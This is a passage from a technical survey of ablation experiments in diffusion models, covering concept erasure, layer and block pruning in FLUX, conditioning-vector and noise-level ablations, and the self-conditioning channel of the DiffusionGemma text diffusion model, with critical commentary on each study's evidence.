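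CAD-Erase zeroes about 0.1% of the weights without retraining, normally in the feed-forward layers of the U-Net. Nguyen and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, one at a time, and used an image classifier to check whether the pictures showed the requested object. They also tried the method on other types of layer:

| Weights zeroed in | Accuracy, erased object | Accuracy, other nine objects |
|---|---|---|
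| No layers | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual blocks | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a concept is localized in a small number of weights. The result for the feed-forward layers is fairly specific, but other concepts lost seven points, although they had hypothesized that these would be unaffected. They acknowledge that some weights probably serve several concepts.

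A rival method, UCE, also erased the objects, by changing the cross-attention layers so that the object's name leads to a different concept. Its reported average accuracy was 3.3% on the erased objects and 78.9% on the others. As with memorized pictures, a successful edit therefore doesn't show where the network stores the concept.

CAD-Erase also reduced nudity. On 4,702 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests, the number of exposed body parts found by a detector fell from 798 to 43, while the CLIP score on ordinary captions hardly changed (31.30 against 31.32). But two attacks that use the model's weights to find adversarial prompts still produced nudity in 68% and 69% of cases, and they produced an erased church in 40% and 48%. Nguyen and colleagues count these results in favour of localization because several other erasing methods did worse. The results also show that the edited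 network can still produce much of what was supposed to have been erased.

### Weights that suppress a concept

Some weights have negative scores, so removing them should strengthen the concept. CAD-Amplify tests this with a different $J$, the denoising error on five photographs of the object with its sign reversed. Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores had these effects:

| Object | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Other objects before | Other objects after |
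|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% | 86.1% | 82.4% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% | 79.2% | 76.3% |
| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% | 78.4% | 74.4% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 77.3% |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4% | 93.4% | 77.9% | 77.6% |

The same procedure raised the number of nudity detections from 798 to 991. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the effects were less even. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 96.4% for parachutes but only from 15.6% to 18.6% for cassette players, and nudity detections rose from 761 to 786.

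Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the network contains components that suppress concepts. This is possible, since some late layers in language models lower the score of the leading answer. But almost any network would have weights with negative scores. Training on billions of images doesn't fit a network perfectly to any five of them, so moving many of the weights towards zero will happen to improve the fit to those five. Zeroing the weights with the most negative scores is therefore a crude form of fine-tuning on five photographs, and it can improve pictures of chain saws even if no weight had the role of suppressing them.

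The size of the improvement is more surprising than the existence of negative scores, but the test may inflate it, because Nguyen and colleagues chose photographs that the classifier already recognized and then used the same classifier to judge the results. Repeating the scoring with five other photographs would show whether it picks out the same weights. The edit could also be compared with ordinary fine-tuning that changes the weights by the same total amount.

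They did try multiplying the negative weights instead of removing them, which should weaken the concept:

| Negative weights multiplied by | Accuracy, target object | Accuracy, other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 35.8% |

Multiplying by 1.5 did not change accuracy, while multiplying by 2 nearly eliminated the object. If the linear approximation held, the first edit would change $J$ half as much as the second. Accuracy may not reflect a moderate change in $J$, because it measures only whether the classifier recognizes the object. Still, adding up scores would poorly predict how these edits change the pictures.

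### Bypassing layers one at a time

At the level of whole blocks there are few enough components to remove each one and look at the pictures. Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, did this with FLUX.1-dev, a version of Flux with 57 layers, each of them a transformer block. They generated 64 images from 64 prompts, then bypassed one layer at a time through its residual connection and generated the same images again. They defined the vitality of layer $\ell$ as

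$$\text{vitality}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s,p} d\big(M_{\text{full}}(s,p),\,M_{-\ell}(s,p)\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of images, $s$ and $p$ are the seed and prompt, and $d$ is the similarity between the two images according to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. A layer has high vitality if bypassing it changes the picture a lot.

The ten most vital layers, 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56, were spread across the depth of the network. Without layer 0, the model produced only noise. Removing layer 18 changed the overall structure of the image and the identity of its subject, while removing layer 56 changed the texture and fine detail. In Stable Diffusion 3, the vital layers were 0, 7, 8 and 9.

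The set of layers depends only slightly on the similarity measure. Avrahami and colleagues repeated the ranking with an earlier version of DINO, with CLIP and with LPIPS, and eight of the ten layers appeared every time. But all four measures, including the original, capture how much the picture changed, not how much worse it became. Layer 0 is clearly necessary for producing any image, but layer 18 might be necessary only for producing this particular dog instead of another equally good one, much like the attention sinks of Stable Diffusion 3.

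Avrahami and colleagues used the ranking for editing. They generate an original and an edited image side by side, and in the vital layers they replace the edited image's attention keys and values (the vectors that other tokens match against and read from) with those of the original. They compared this with replacing them in all layers, or in the same number of non-vital layers:

| Layers that receive the original's keys and values | Match with the new prompt | Similarity to the original | Match between the change in image and in prompt |
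|---|---|---|---|
| Vital | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Non-vital | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| All | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

With all layers, the model copied the original and ignored the edit. Using only the vital layers kept most of the original while still allowing the change. This result is better evidence about the layers than the bypass alone, because a ranking based on removal correctly predicted the effect of a different intervention. However, Avrahami and colleagues report only one selection of non-vital layers. Several random selections spread over the same depths would make a stronger comparison.

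### Deleting a block and compressing it

Zavadski, Heid and colleagues (2026), in *Importance-Aware Low-Rank Distillation of Diffusion Transformers*, also probed FLUX.1-dev one block at a time, but they wanted to know how much worse the pictures became. For that reason they compared whole sets of images instead of matching pairs, using CMMD, the CLIP maximum mean discrepancy. CLIP turns every image into a vector, and

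$$\mathrm{CMMD} = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are vectors from one set, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. The function $k$ is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If both sets have the same distribution, vectors are as close across sets as within them, and CMMD is about zero. Unlike FID, CMMD can detect differences beyond the mean and covariance. Zavadski and colleagues preferred it because it is more stable when the number of images changes.

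They tried two changes to each block, without retraining. The first was deletion, which passes the block's input on unchanged. The second was low-rank compression, which approximates each weight matrix by the product of two thinner ones and keeps only the directions in which the matrix acts most strongly. Compression removed 60% of the block's parameters, which leaves a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix with 614 directions, a fifth of the original number.

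| Change to one block | CMMD per parameter removed, mean ± spread over blocks |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 1.18 ± 3.36 |
| Low-rank compression | 0.23 ± 0.65 |

Deleting an early block could make generation fail completely, which agrees with what Avrahami and colleagues found for layer 0. Dividing by the number of parameters removed makes deletion look less harmful relative to compression, because deletion removes the whole block and compression removes only 60% of it. The difference in total harm is therefore larger than it appears in the table.

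The spread is nearly three times the mean, and CMMD is essentially never negative, so most blocks must score below the mean and a few far above it. For example, six or seven blocks scoring near 11 and about 50 scoring zero would give roughly the same mean and spread. The mean of 1.18 is therefore a poor guide to a typical block, and a few early blocks could account for most of the gap between deletion and compression. The median and the individual scores would be more informative. Compression reduced the mean and the spread by about the same factor, so harm remained about as uneven across blocks.

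Deletion tests whether the rest of the network can work without anything the block adds, while compression tests whether the block can work with fewer directions. A block might be essential and still easy to compress, if it needs only a few strong directions. Another might use all its directions for something that hardly affects the picture, and so be safe to delete. The low scores for compression therefore don't show that blocks are unnecessary, and the high scores for deletion don't show that a block needs all its parameters.

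Deleting block 0, like deleting the U-Net's middle block, isn't strictly an ablation, because it may also remove a fixed offset that later blocks depend on. Replacing what block 0 adds with its average at each timestep would show whether this is why the block looks so important.

### Why single scores don't add up

By the threshold that Avrahami and colleagues chose, 47 of the 57 layers are not vital, but obviously one can't remove all 47. The table uses made-up losses, in points out of 100, to show what can go wrong:

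| Pair | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Sum | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, which can replace each other | 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| C and D, where D only passes on C's result | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| E and F, which are independent | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

Removing A or B alone does little damage because the other compensates, like $u$ and $v$ in the $\max(u,v)$ example. The high scores of C and D count the same loss twice, since D has no effect once C is gone. Someone removing two of the six components based on these scores would choose A and B and lose 40 points. Removing A and E would lose only 12, provided they don't interact.

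*FAIR-Pruner* measures this interaction by subtracting the separate losses from the joint loss. *FAIR-Pruner* (2025) also allows for a set of components $T$ that are already missing. With $\Delta$ for the loss from removing a set,

$$I(u,v \mid T) = \Delta(T \cup \{u,v\}) - \Delta(T \cup \{u\}) - \Delta(T \cup \{v\}) + \Delta(T)$$

When no other components are removed, the interaction is +36 for A and B, −30 for C and D, and 0 for E and F. But it can change as more components are removed, so testing every pair in the intact network isn't enough. FLUX.1-dev has 1,596 pairs of layers and about 43 billion sets of ten. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), a study of language models, gives another reason why the losses from individual removals don't sum to the loss from removing the same layers together: removing one layer changes the activations that later layers receive, so their scores were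 measured under different conditions.

CAD's scores have the same problem. If $J = w_1 w_2$ with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, each weight scores 6, which is exactly the loss from removing it alone. Adding the scores predicts a loss of 12 from removing both, although $J$ was only 6.

### Measured comparisons

In *LAPTOP-Diff*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) compared removing layers one at a time with removing them together in the U-Nets of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. They removed sets of layers containing up to 90% of the prunable parameters and measured the squared distance between the noise estimates of the pruned and intact networks. This distance was close to the sum of the distances for the layers removed one at a time. They also measured the changes in denoising loss and CLIP score, but neither was consistently additive in both models.

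There is a simple reason why squared distances might add up. Suppose removing one layer shifts the noise estimate by a vector $a$ and removing another shifts it by $b$. If removing both shifts it by $a + b$, the squared distance is

$$\|a+b\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|b\|^2 + 2\,a\cdot b$$

and the last term is near zero if the two shifts are unrelated. *Efficient Joint Optimization of Layer-Adaptive Weight Pruning in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) derives additivity from much the same assumptions, for changes small enough that a linear approximation holds. It is surprising that the sum still works when most of the network is missing. Zhang and colleagues show the agreement in a plot and give no figure for the typical error. Their measure also covers only the noise estimate, not a finished picture.

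They used the single-layer distances to choose which layers to remove, then retrained the smaller networks. These are the resulting ImageReward scores, compared with those for other ways of choosing:

| Layers chosen by | SDXL, half removed | Stable Diffusion 1.5, a third removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 1.177 | 0.144 |
| Size of the weights | 0.476 | −0.311 |
| First-order estimate from the gradient | 0.929 | −0.306 |
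| Change in denoising loss | 0.940 | −0.325 |
| Change in CLIP score | 0.961 | −0.372 |
| Distance from the intact noise estimate | 0.984 | −0.219 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of their measure to its additivity. Among the three measures based on actual removal, the more additive ones led to better networks in both models. But this evidence is limited to three measures and two models, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5 the gradient estimate beat two of the three. The selected layers included the entire middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is consistent with the deletion experiments on that block.

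The pattern is much less regular in finished pictures from a diffusion transformer. Zavadski and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked blocks of FLUX.1-dev together, without retraining, and compared this with compressing many blocks to reach the same total size. They averaged the quality loss over GenEval, DPG and HPS-v2.

| Parameters kept | Quality loss, blocks deleted | Quality loss, blocks compressed |
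|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| 80% | 28.3% | 6.7% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 9.9% |

Deletion was the better choice for a small reduction, so some blocks are close to dispensable in the intact model, despite the high average score for deleting a block. The losses then grew very quickly as more blocks were deleted. Some acceleration would occur even if the losses were additive, because the least important blocks go first. Zavadski and colleagues don't report benchmark scores for deleting each of these blocks alone, which are needed to calculate how much the deletions interact. The collapse at 70% does show that a ranking can work for a few deletions without indicating how many more blocks can be deleted.

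A ranking can still help if the edit is gentle and retraining follows. Zavadski and colleagues compressed the model in three ways and retrained it each time, and these were the quality losses:

| Parameters kept | Random ranking | All blocks compressed equally | Ranking from single-block tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 57% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 49% | 9.7% | 6.2% | 4.7% |

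The measured ranking did best in every case, but its advantage over equal compression was modest. Benchmarks may also miss some of what the smaller models lose. In Zavadski and colleagues' examples, heavily compressed models still make attractive pictures but no longer reproduce the Tower of Pisa or Bugs Bunny faithfully. To compress the model further, the researchers remeasured the blocks' importance in the compressed network instead of relying on the original ranking.

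## Conditioning vectors, removed after training or before it

Some of the compression experiments retrained the network after cutting it, which changes what they test. Removing an input from a trained network tests whether that network needs it, while training without the input from the start tests whether the task needs it. The two tests can give different results, and researchers have tried both on the vectors that encode the noise level and the class or prompt in a diffusion model.

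In a class-conditional DiT, the scales, shifts and gates come from the conditioning vector, which is the sum of a learned class vector and a timestep vector. The network has no other source of information about the class.

### Vectors that are 99% alike

Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, examined six such models trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Each conditioning vector $c$ has 1,152 entries. They measured how alike the vectors of different classes are by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They also calculated the participation ratio,

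$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i |c_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

which is 1,152 if all the entries are equally large and 1 if only a single entry differs from zero.

| Model | Similarity, class plus timestep | Similarity, class vector alone | PR of the sum, as a share of 1,152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 0.900 | 0.777 | 10.5% |
| SiT | 0.985 | 0.544 | 2.3% |
| MDT | 0.991 | 0.854 | 1.6% |
| LightningDiT | 0.978 | 0.717 | 2.1% |
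| MG | 0.993 | 0.685 | 1.7% |
| REPA | 0.995 | 0.519 | 1.5% |

The similarity exceeds 99% in three of the six models. Much of it comes from the timestep vector, which is the same for every class at a given step. The class vectors alone are much less alike, and their participation ratios are between 36% and 70%. In U-ViT, which doesn't add the two vectors, the class vectors have a similarity of 0.002. Adding the timestep vector to them raises their similarity to 0.979.

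A two-dimensional example shows how a network can still tell such classes apart. Let class A have the vector (20, 1) and class B the vector (20, −1). Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{20\cdot 20 - 1\cdot 1}{20^2+1^2} = \frac{399}{401} \approx 0.995$$

about the same as in REPA. A layer that computes $c_1 + 5c_2 - 20$ outputs 5 for A and −5 for B, so it separates them easily. The high similarity only reflects the size of the shared part. Subtracting (20, 0) from both vectors changes the similarity from 0.995 to −1 without changing the difference between the classes.

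The same layer shows what can happen when a researcher removes one of the entries:

| Change to the vector | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −5 |
| First entry set to zero | −15 | −25 |
| First entry set to its mean, 20 | 5 | −5 |
| Second entry set to zero, which is also its mean | 0 | 0 |

The large entry contains no information about the class, but zeroing it pushes both outputs far from their usual values. Zeroing the small entry removes the distinction between A and B.

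### Zeroing small and large entries

Pham and colleagues set entries of the conditioning vector to zero in REPA, without retraining, and generated 5,000 images for each version.

| Entries set to zero at every step | Number | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.17 | 176.0 |
| Smaller than 0.01 | 448 (39%) | 7.21 | 172.0 |
| Smaller than 0.02 | 762 (66%) | 9.22 | 125.2 |
| Smaller than 0.05 | 1,110 (96%) | 56.2 | 20.5 |
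| Larger than 5 | 2 | 7.85 | 164.2 |
| Larger than 1 | 8 | 523.8 | 1.95 |

They conclude that removing up to two thirds of the entries leaves quality largely unaffected. That is true at 39%, but removing 66% lowered the Inception Score by 29%. For MG and LightningDiT, they report scores only for removing 39%, which changed FID by less than 0.1. They also say that pruning can improve the images, but REPA's FID improved by only 0.01, far too small a change to mean much with 5,000 images.

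Zeroing two thirds of the entries also changes the vector less than that share suggests. The 762 smallest entries together have a length of at most 0.41, while the two entries above 5 and six more above 1 give the vector a length of at least 7.5, so the change is less than 6% of the vector's length. But if the differences between classes point in unrelated directions, a similarity of 0.995 means that the part specific to each class is only about 7% as long as the shared part, so the small entries may well contain some of it.

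Zeroing the eight largest entries destroyed the images, which Pham and colleagues take as evidence that the large entries hold the class information. Their better evidence is that most of the variation between classes occurs in 15 to 20 large entries. A network that had lost only the class could still generate good images of the wrong classes, so the FID of 524 suggests that zeroing removed more than the class. As in the example, it probably also removed an offset that the network relies on. Replacing the eight entries with their average over classes at each timestep would show how much of the damage comes from losing the class.

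The large entries aren't sufficient either. With 1,110 entries removed and only the 42 largest left, the images were still poor. All these tests changed the sum of the class and timestep vectors, so they can't show which of the two the network needed.

### Reading the noise level from the image

A network trained without the class vector couldn't determine which class to draw, because the starting noise doesn't contain that information. The noise level, however, is often visible in the image. Clear sky should be smooth, for example, so any speckle there is a measure of the noise. *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (2026) notes that classical noise estimators use low-texture patches in this way.

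More pixels make the estimate more precise. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?*, calculated how precise for the mixture $z = (1-t)x + t\epsilon$ that flow matching uses (rectified flow is a form of it). If the clean image $x$ is a single known image with $d$ numbers, every $t$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and the true value is $t_*$, then the remaining uncertainty about $t$ is

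$$\mathrm{Var}(t \mid z) \approx \frac{t_*^2}{2d}$$

provided that $1/d$ is much smaller than both $t_*$ and $1-t_*$. A 32×32 colour image has $d = 3{,}072$, so at $t_* = 0.5$ the standard deviation is about 0.006.

A denoiser doesn't know the clean image, of course. Chávez (2026), in *On the Redundancy of Timestep Embeddings in Diffusion Models*, proves a result that doesn't assume it does. In the notation used for denoising at the start, let $C$ be the mean squared pixel value of the clean image. As the number of pixels grows, the mean squared value of the noisy image approaches

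$$\frac{\|x_t\|^2}{d} \to 1 + \bar\alpha_t\,(C-1)$$

If clean images have a mean squared value of $C = 0.25$ and the noisy image has a mean squared value of 0.7, then $\bar\alpha_t = (1 - 0.7)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.4$. This works if the noise is independent of the image, the mean squared value of clean images converges to the same $C$ as the dimension grows, and $C$ isn't 1, because when $C = 1$ the noisy image has a mean squared value of 1 at every noise level. Chávez also proves that if the noisy image determines the noise level exactly, the best possible network without the timestep makes the same estimates as the best possible network with it.

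Real photographs have different values of $C$. If a brighter photograph has $C = 0.5$, the same measurement of 0.7 would mean $\bar\alpha_t = 0.6$ instead of 0.4. A network would therefore also need other cues, such as the image's smoothness. Because such cues exist, $C = 1$ doesn't make the task impossible. Chávez argues that a network can look at small regions, where the mean squared value often differs from 1 even if it equals 1 over the whole image.

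Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, justify generation without the noise level under a different condition, that the data have far fewer intrinsic dimensions than the space they lie in. If clean images vary in only a few directions, the other directions contain only noise, and its size gives the noise level. Chávez objects that an autoencoder's latents have far fewer directions that contain only noise, because compression removes them.

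Sahraee-Ardakan, Delbracio and Milanfar (2026), in *The Geometry of Noise*, tested the effect of dimension. They placed points from concentric circles in spaces of 2, 8, 32 or 128 dimensions and trained small networks without giving them the noise level. In two dimensions, the generated points were diffuse whichever target the network predicted. At 8 and 32 dimensions, flow matching produced clean circles, while a network that predicts the noise left points scattered around them, and at 128 dimensions both worked.

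When the noise level remains uncertain, the best a network can do is to average. Sun and colleagues show that its ideal output is

$$R(z) = \mathbb{E}_{t \mid z}\big[R(z \mid t)\big]$$

where $R(z \mid t)$ is the ideal output for a known noise level. The less certain the noise level, the more this average mixes outputs meant for different levels.

### Training without the noise level

Sun and colleagues trained a range of models on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without the noise level as an input. The sampler still follows its usual schedule, so only the network lacks the noise level. Some samplers are deterministic after the starting noise, while others add fresh noise at each step.

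| Model and sampler | FID with noise level | FID without |
|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, deterministic (Euler, 100 steps) | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Flow matching, deterministic (RK45) | 2.53 | 2.63 |
| uEDM, designed to work without the noise level | 2.04 | 2.23 |
| EDM, deterministic (Heun) | 1.99 | 3.36 |
| iDDPM, fresh noise, 500 steps | 3.13 | 5.51 |
| ADM, fresh noise | 2.70 | 5.27 |
| DDIM, fresh noise, 100 steps | 8.07 | 10.85 |
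| DDIM, deterministic, 100 steps | 3.99 | 40.90 |

Flow matching did about as well without noise-level conditioning, and most of the other models got moderately worse. Only DDIM with a deterministic sampler failed badly. Its images still had recognizable shapes, but they were noisy or oversaturated.

Errors at each step can explain this difference. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the two samples after $k$ steps, one generated with the noise level and one without, from the same seed. Sun and colleagues derive a bound that amounts to

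$$e_{k+1} \le (\kappa_k + |\eta_k| L_k)\,e_k + |\eta_k|\,\delta_k$$

Here $\kappa_k$ and $\eta_k$ are the weights the sampler gives to the current image and the network's output, $L_k$ limits how fast the ideal output changes with the image, and $\delta_k$ limits the error from not knowing the noise level. The bound has the same form as the simplified model of ablation over many steps. It assumes that the networks fit their training targets perfectly and that the limits hold at every step. The total bound was orders of magnitude larger for DDIM than for EDM, flow matching and uEDM, which matches the results.

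DDIM's network predicts the noise. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues show that a deterministic sampler multiplies errors in that prediction by a factor that grows without limit as the image becomes clean. With flow matching, the factor stays at 1. Adding fresh noise at each step reduced the damage, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the errors then partly cancel. Whether the task needs the noise level therefore depends on what the network predicts and how the sampler uses that prediction.

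Chávez disputes that predicting noise is unstable without the timestep, and trained both a U-Net and a DiT to do it:

| Data and network | FID with timestep | FID without |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, DiT | 70.04 | 70.48 |
| CelebA faces, U-Net | 69.82 | 63.63 |
| CIFAR-10, DiT | 51.32 | 34.74 |
| CIFAR-10, U-Net | 52.67 | 41.18 |

Removing the timestep helped in three of the four cases, but all these models are poor. The U-Net's improved score of 41.18 on CIFAR-10 is about as bad as the 40.90 that Sun and colleagues count as a catastrophic failure. The results don't show that a good noise-predicting model could work without the timestep under a deterministic sampler.

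To find the source of the remaining error, Sun and colleagues also trained models that received a second network's estimate of the noise level. These did about as well as the models that received no noise level, even when the second network had been trained with the true noise levels. This suggests that models without the input infer the noise level about as well as a dedicated estimator does, and that they lose quality because the image leaves some uncertainty about that level.

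Larger models give similar results. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that text-to-image models trained with flow matching benefited little from the noise level input, or from the whole mechanism of scales, shifts and gates. Their final model, with 3 billion parameters, omits that mechanism. *Distance Marching for Generative Modeling* (2026) reports that its method, which doesn't use the noise level, has an FID on ImageNet 13.6% lower on average than flow matching with the noise level. But the method also changes the training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the input.

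### A summary vector that some models ignore

Like Stable Diffusion 3, many text-to-image models receive the prompt both as a full sequence of text tokens and as a summary vector, which usually comes from CLIP. Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, removed each source in turn from two finished models. They used 1,000 short prompts of 10 tokens and 1,000 long ones of 77. These are the ImageReward scores, on the paper's scale:

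| Model and prompts | Intact | Summary vector set to zero | Main text encoder removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX schnell, short | 6.2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| FLUX schnell, long | 10.3 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| HiDream-Fast, short | 7.9 | 8.1 | −21.5 |
| HiDream-Fast, long | 12.8 | 13.0 | −20.8 |

By this measure, HiDream-Fast doesn't need the summary vector, and FLUX schnell needs it only for short prompts. With long prompts, FLUX schnell's images closely resembled the originals, which is stronger evidence than an unchanged average score. The resemblance also suggests that zeroing the vector doesn't remove an important fixed offset, since that should have harmed the images from long prompts too.

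A vector that normally has little or no effect on a model's output can still be used to change it. Starodubcev and colleagues added the difference between the modulation vectors for two contrasting descriptions, such as "long hair" and "short hair", with extra weight. This could change the length of a person's hair or the style of a car. When they steered HiDream towards more attractive images, people preferred the aesthetics of the result in 60% of comparisons. As with edits in the middle of the U-Net, the later layers can respond to values they don't normally receive.

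### What the network needs and what the task needs

A small example shows why a successful retraining doesn't mean that the original network ignored the input. Suppose a network must output the noise level $t$. It receives $t$ directly, and it can also measure the speckle $h$ in the image, which always equals $t$. Three different networks would all do this perfectly:

| What the trained network computes | Output when $t = 4$ | Output after setting the input $t$ to zero |
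|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 4 | 0 |
| $(t+h)/2$ | 4 | 2 |
| $h$ | 4 | 4 |

A new network trained without the input learns to output $h$ and gets a perfect score, whichever of the three the original was. Its success depends on the task, the data and the architecture, so it is not evidence about the original weights. The original might have relied entirely on $t$, as its designers intended.

The inference works better in the other direction. A finished network with an input removed is itself a network without that input. If it still does the task, the task can't need the input. And if even careful training can't produce a network that does without the input, the original network almost certainly needed it too. That leaves these combinations:

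| | The task needs the input | The task doesn't need the input |
|---|---|---|
| This network needs it | The prompt in HiDream-Fast; very probably the noise level in DDIM with a deterministic sampler | The summary vector in FLUX schnell, for short prompts |
| This network doesn't need it | Impossible for the same outcome and standard | The summary vector in HiDream-Fast |

The task needs the prompt's information but not a particular encoder, since another could supply it. FLUX schnell is a less certain case than the table suggests. Zeng and colleagues show that a good model can do without a summary vector, but their controlled experiments used benchmarks with long or automatically rewritten prompts, and FLUX schnell needs the vector for prompts of about ten tokens. Similarly, the trained LLaMA2 models need their massive activations, but language modeling probably doesn't require them.

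A similar case to the impossible combination would be an input that helps a network learn a task but becomes unnecessary after training. The trained network would work without the input, but a network trained without it would fail. The input would then be needed to learn the task but not to perform it. None of these studies reports an example.

Flow matching hardly needs the noise level, but these experiments don't show whether a network trained with it relies on it. The closest evidence comes from *TSGate*, whose timestep bias could be replaced with its mean with almost no harm. A similar test on a trained flow-matching model could replace the whole timestep vector, first with its average over all steps and then with the vector for a wrong step. If the average did little harm but the wrong step did a lot, the network would be using the timestep when it is available but able to work without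 it.

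## The channel between denoising steps in DiffusionGemma

In DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, anything computed in one denoising step must pass through a channel to reach the next. By contrast, the U-Net's middle block and the blocks of a diffusion transformer all have connections that bypass them. Researchers have narrowed part of DiffusionGemma's channel without lowering the model's test scores, but they haven't reported the effect of removing that part entirely.

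### How the model writes

DiffusionGemma generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, which the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) calls canvases. Each canvas starts as random tokens drawn from a vocabulary of about 262,000, whereas the masked diffusion models whose attention sinks Rulli and colleagues studied start from placeholders. At each denoising step, the network takes the whole canvas as input and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

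A sampler then draws a token for each position, keeps the draws where the network is confident and replaces the others with new random tokens. It measures confidence by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability. The sampler accepts positions in order of increasing entropy until their total entropy exceeds 0.1. A position split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so the sampler can accept at most one such position per step.

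The sampler redoes this selection at every step, so any token can change until the canvas is finished. A canvas takes at most 48 steps, but the average is about 12 because the sampler stops once the predictions are confident and stable. The model then adds the finished canvas to its context and starts the next one.

### What one step passes to the next

DiffusionGemma passes two things from one step to the next, the tokens on the canvas and a self-conditioning matrix with one row per position. The matrix is

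$$S^t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\ell^t/\tau_t\right) W_E$$

where $\ell^t$ contains the network's scores for every token at step $t$, and $W_E$ is the table of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. The temperature $\tau_t$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps and sharpens the probabilities. Row $i$ is therefore a probability-weighted average of token embeddings:

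$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\,e_v$$

At the next step, a small feed-forward network transforms each row, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the canvas token at that position.

The network also reads stored activations from the prompt and from earlier canvases. These stay fixed while it denoises a canvas, so they can't carry results from one step to another. The tokens and the matrix together are therefore a structural bottleneck for everything the model computes within a canvas. Neither is a bottleneck by itself, because information can pass through the other.

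The two routes overlap because the sampler draws the tokens from the same probabilities that form the matrix. If the network is nearly certain about a position, the token there contains almost as much information as the matrix row. The sampler usually replaces uncertain tokens with random ones, so only the row preserves those predictions. Gao notes in *DiffusionGemma Explained* that the network can also identify the random tokens by comparing each token with its row.

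### Restricting the matrix to a few tokens

People can read the canvas tokens directly, but not the matrix. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would still work with a matrix built from a few likely tokens. At every position and step, they kept the probabilities of some tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. One version kept the eight most likely tokens, and another kept those with a probability of at least 0.03.

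Both versions matched the unrestricted model on tests of coding, mathematics and graduate-level science. Keeping fewer tokens tended to lower the scores. Restricting the tokens isn't an ablation by the definition used so far, because it narrows a component without removing it, as compressing a block of FLUX.1-dev does.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, "8", "9" and "12", with the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and we keep only the likeliest one:

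| | "8" | "9" | "12" | Row of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.3) |
| Other two share the remaining 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Other two get zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |

If "12" had been the second choice, with a probability of 0.3 and "9" at 0.1, the unrestricted row would have been (0.3, 0.1), but the restricted row would still be (0.4, 0.2). The restriction therefore preserves the first choice and its probability but erases the difference between the other two.

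The bottom row shows an alternative mentioned by Engels and colleagues that makes the network look certain of "8". Their own method avoids that problem but raises the probability of tokens the network had given almost no probability. They warn that such an even spread is unlike the model's usual inputs and could itself do harm, which Li and Janson would call spoofing. The test may therefore exaggerate how much the model depends on the discarded tokens. This can't explain the good scores with eight tokens, but it could explain some of the loss when fewer remain.

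The threshold of 0.03 keeps at most 33 tokens per position. If no token reaches it, the row becomes the plain average of all the embeddings and contains no information about the text, so the restriction does amount to ablating the row at that position.

A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, examined why tighter restrictions lowered the scores and found that the restricted model often got stuck repeating a single token and never reached an answer. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* lists such repetition as a rare fault of the intact model too, and attributes it to the small number of denoising steps.

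The follow-up therefore used 96 steps instead of 48, higher temperatures and a stricter limit for accepting tokens. This largely restored the scores, even when only the most likely token was kept at each position. The follow-up concludes that the earlier loss was mostly an artifact of the sampler. However, doubling the steps also gives the model twice as many chances to pass information between steps, so one token per position might be enough at 96 steps but not at 48.

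### Opaque serial depth

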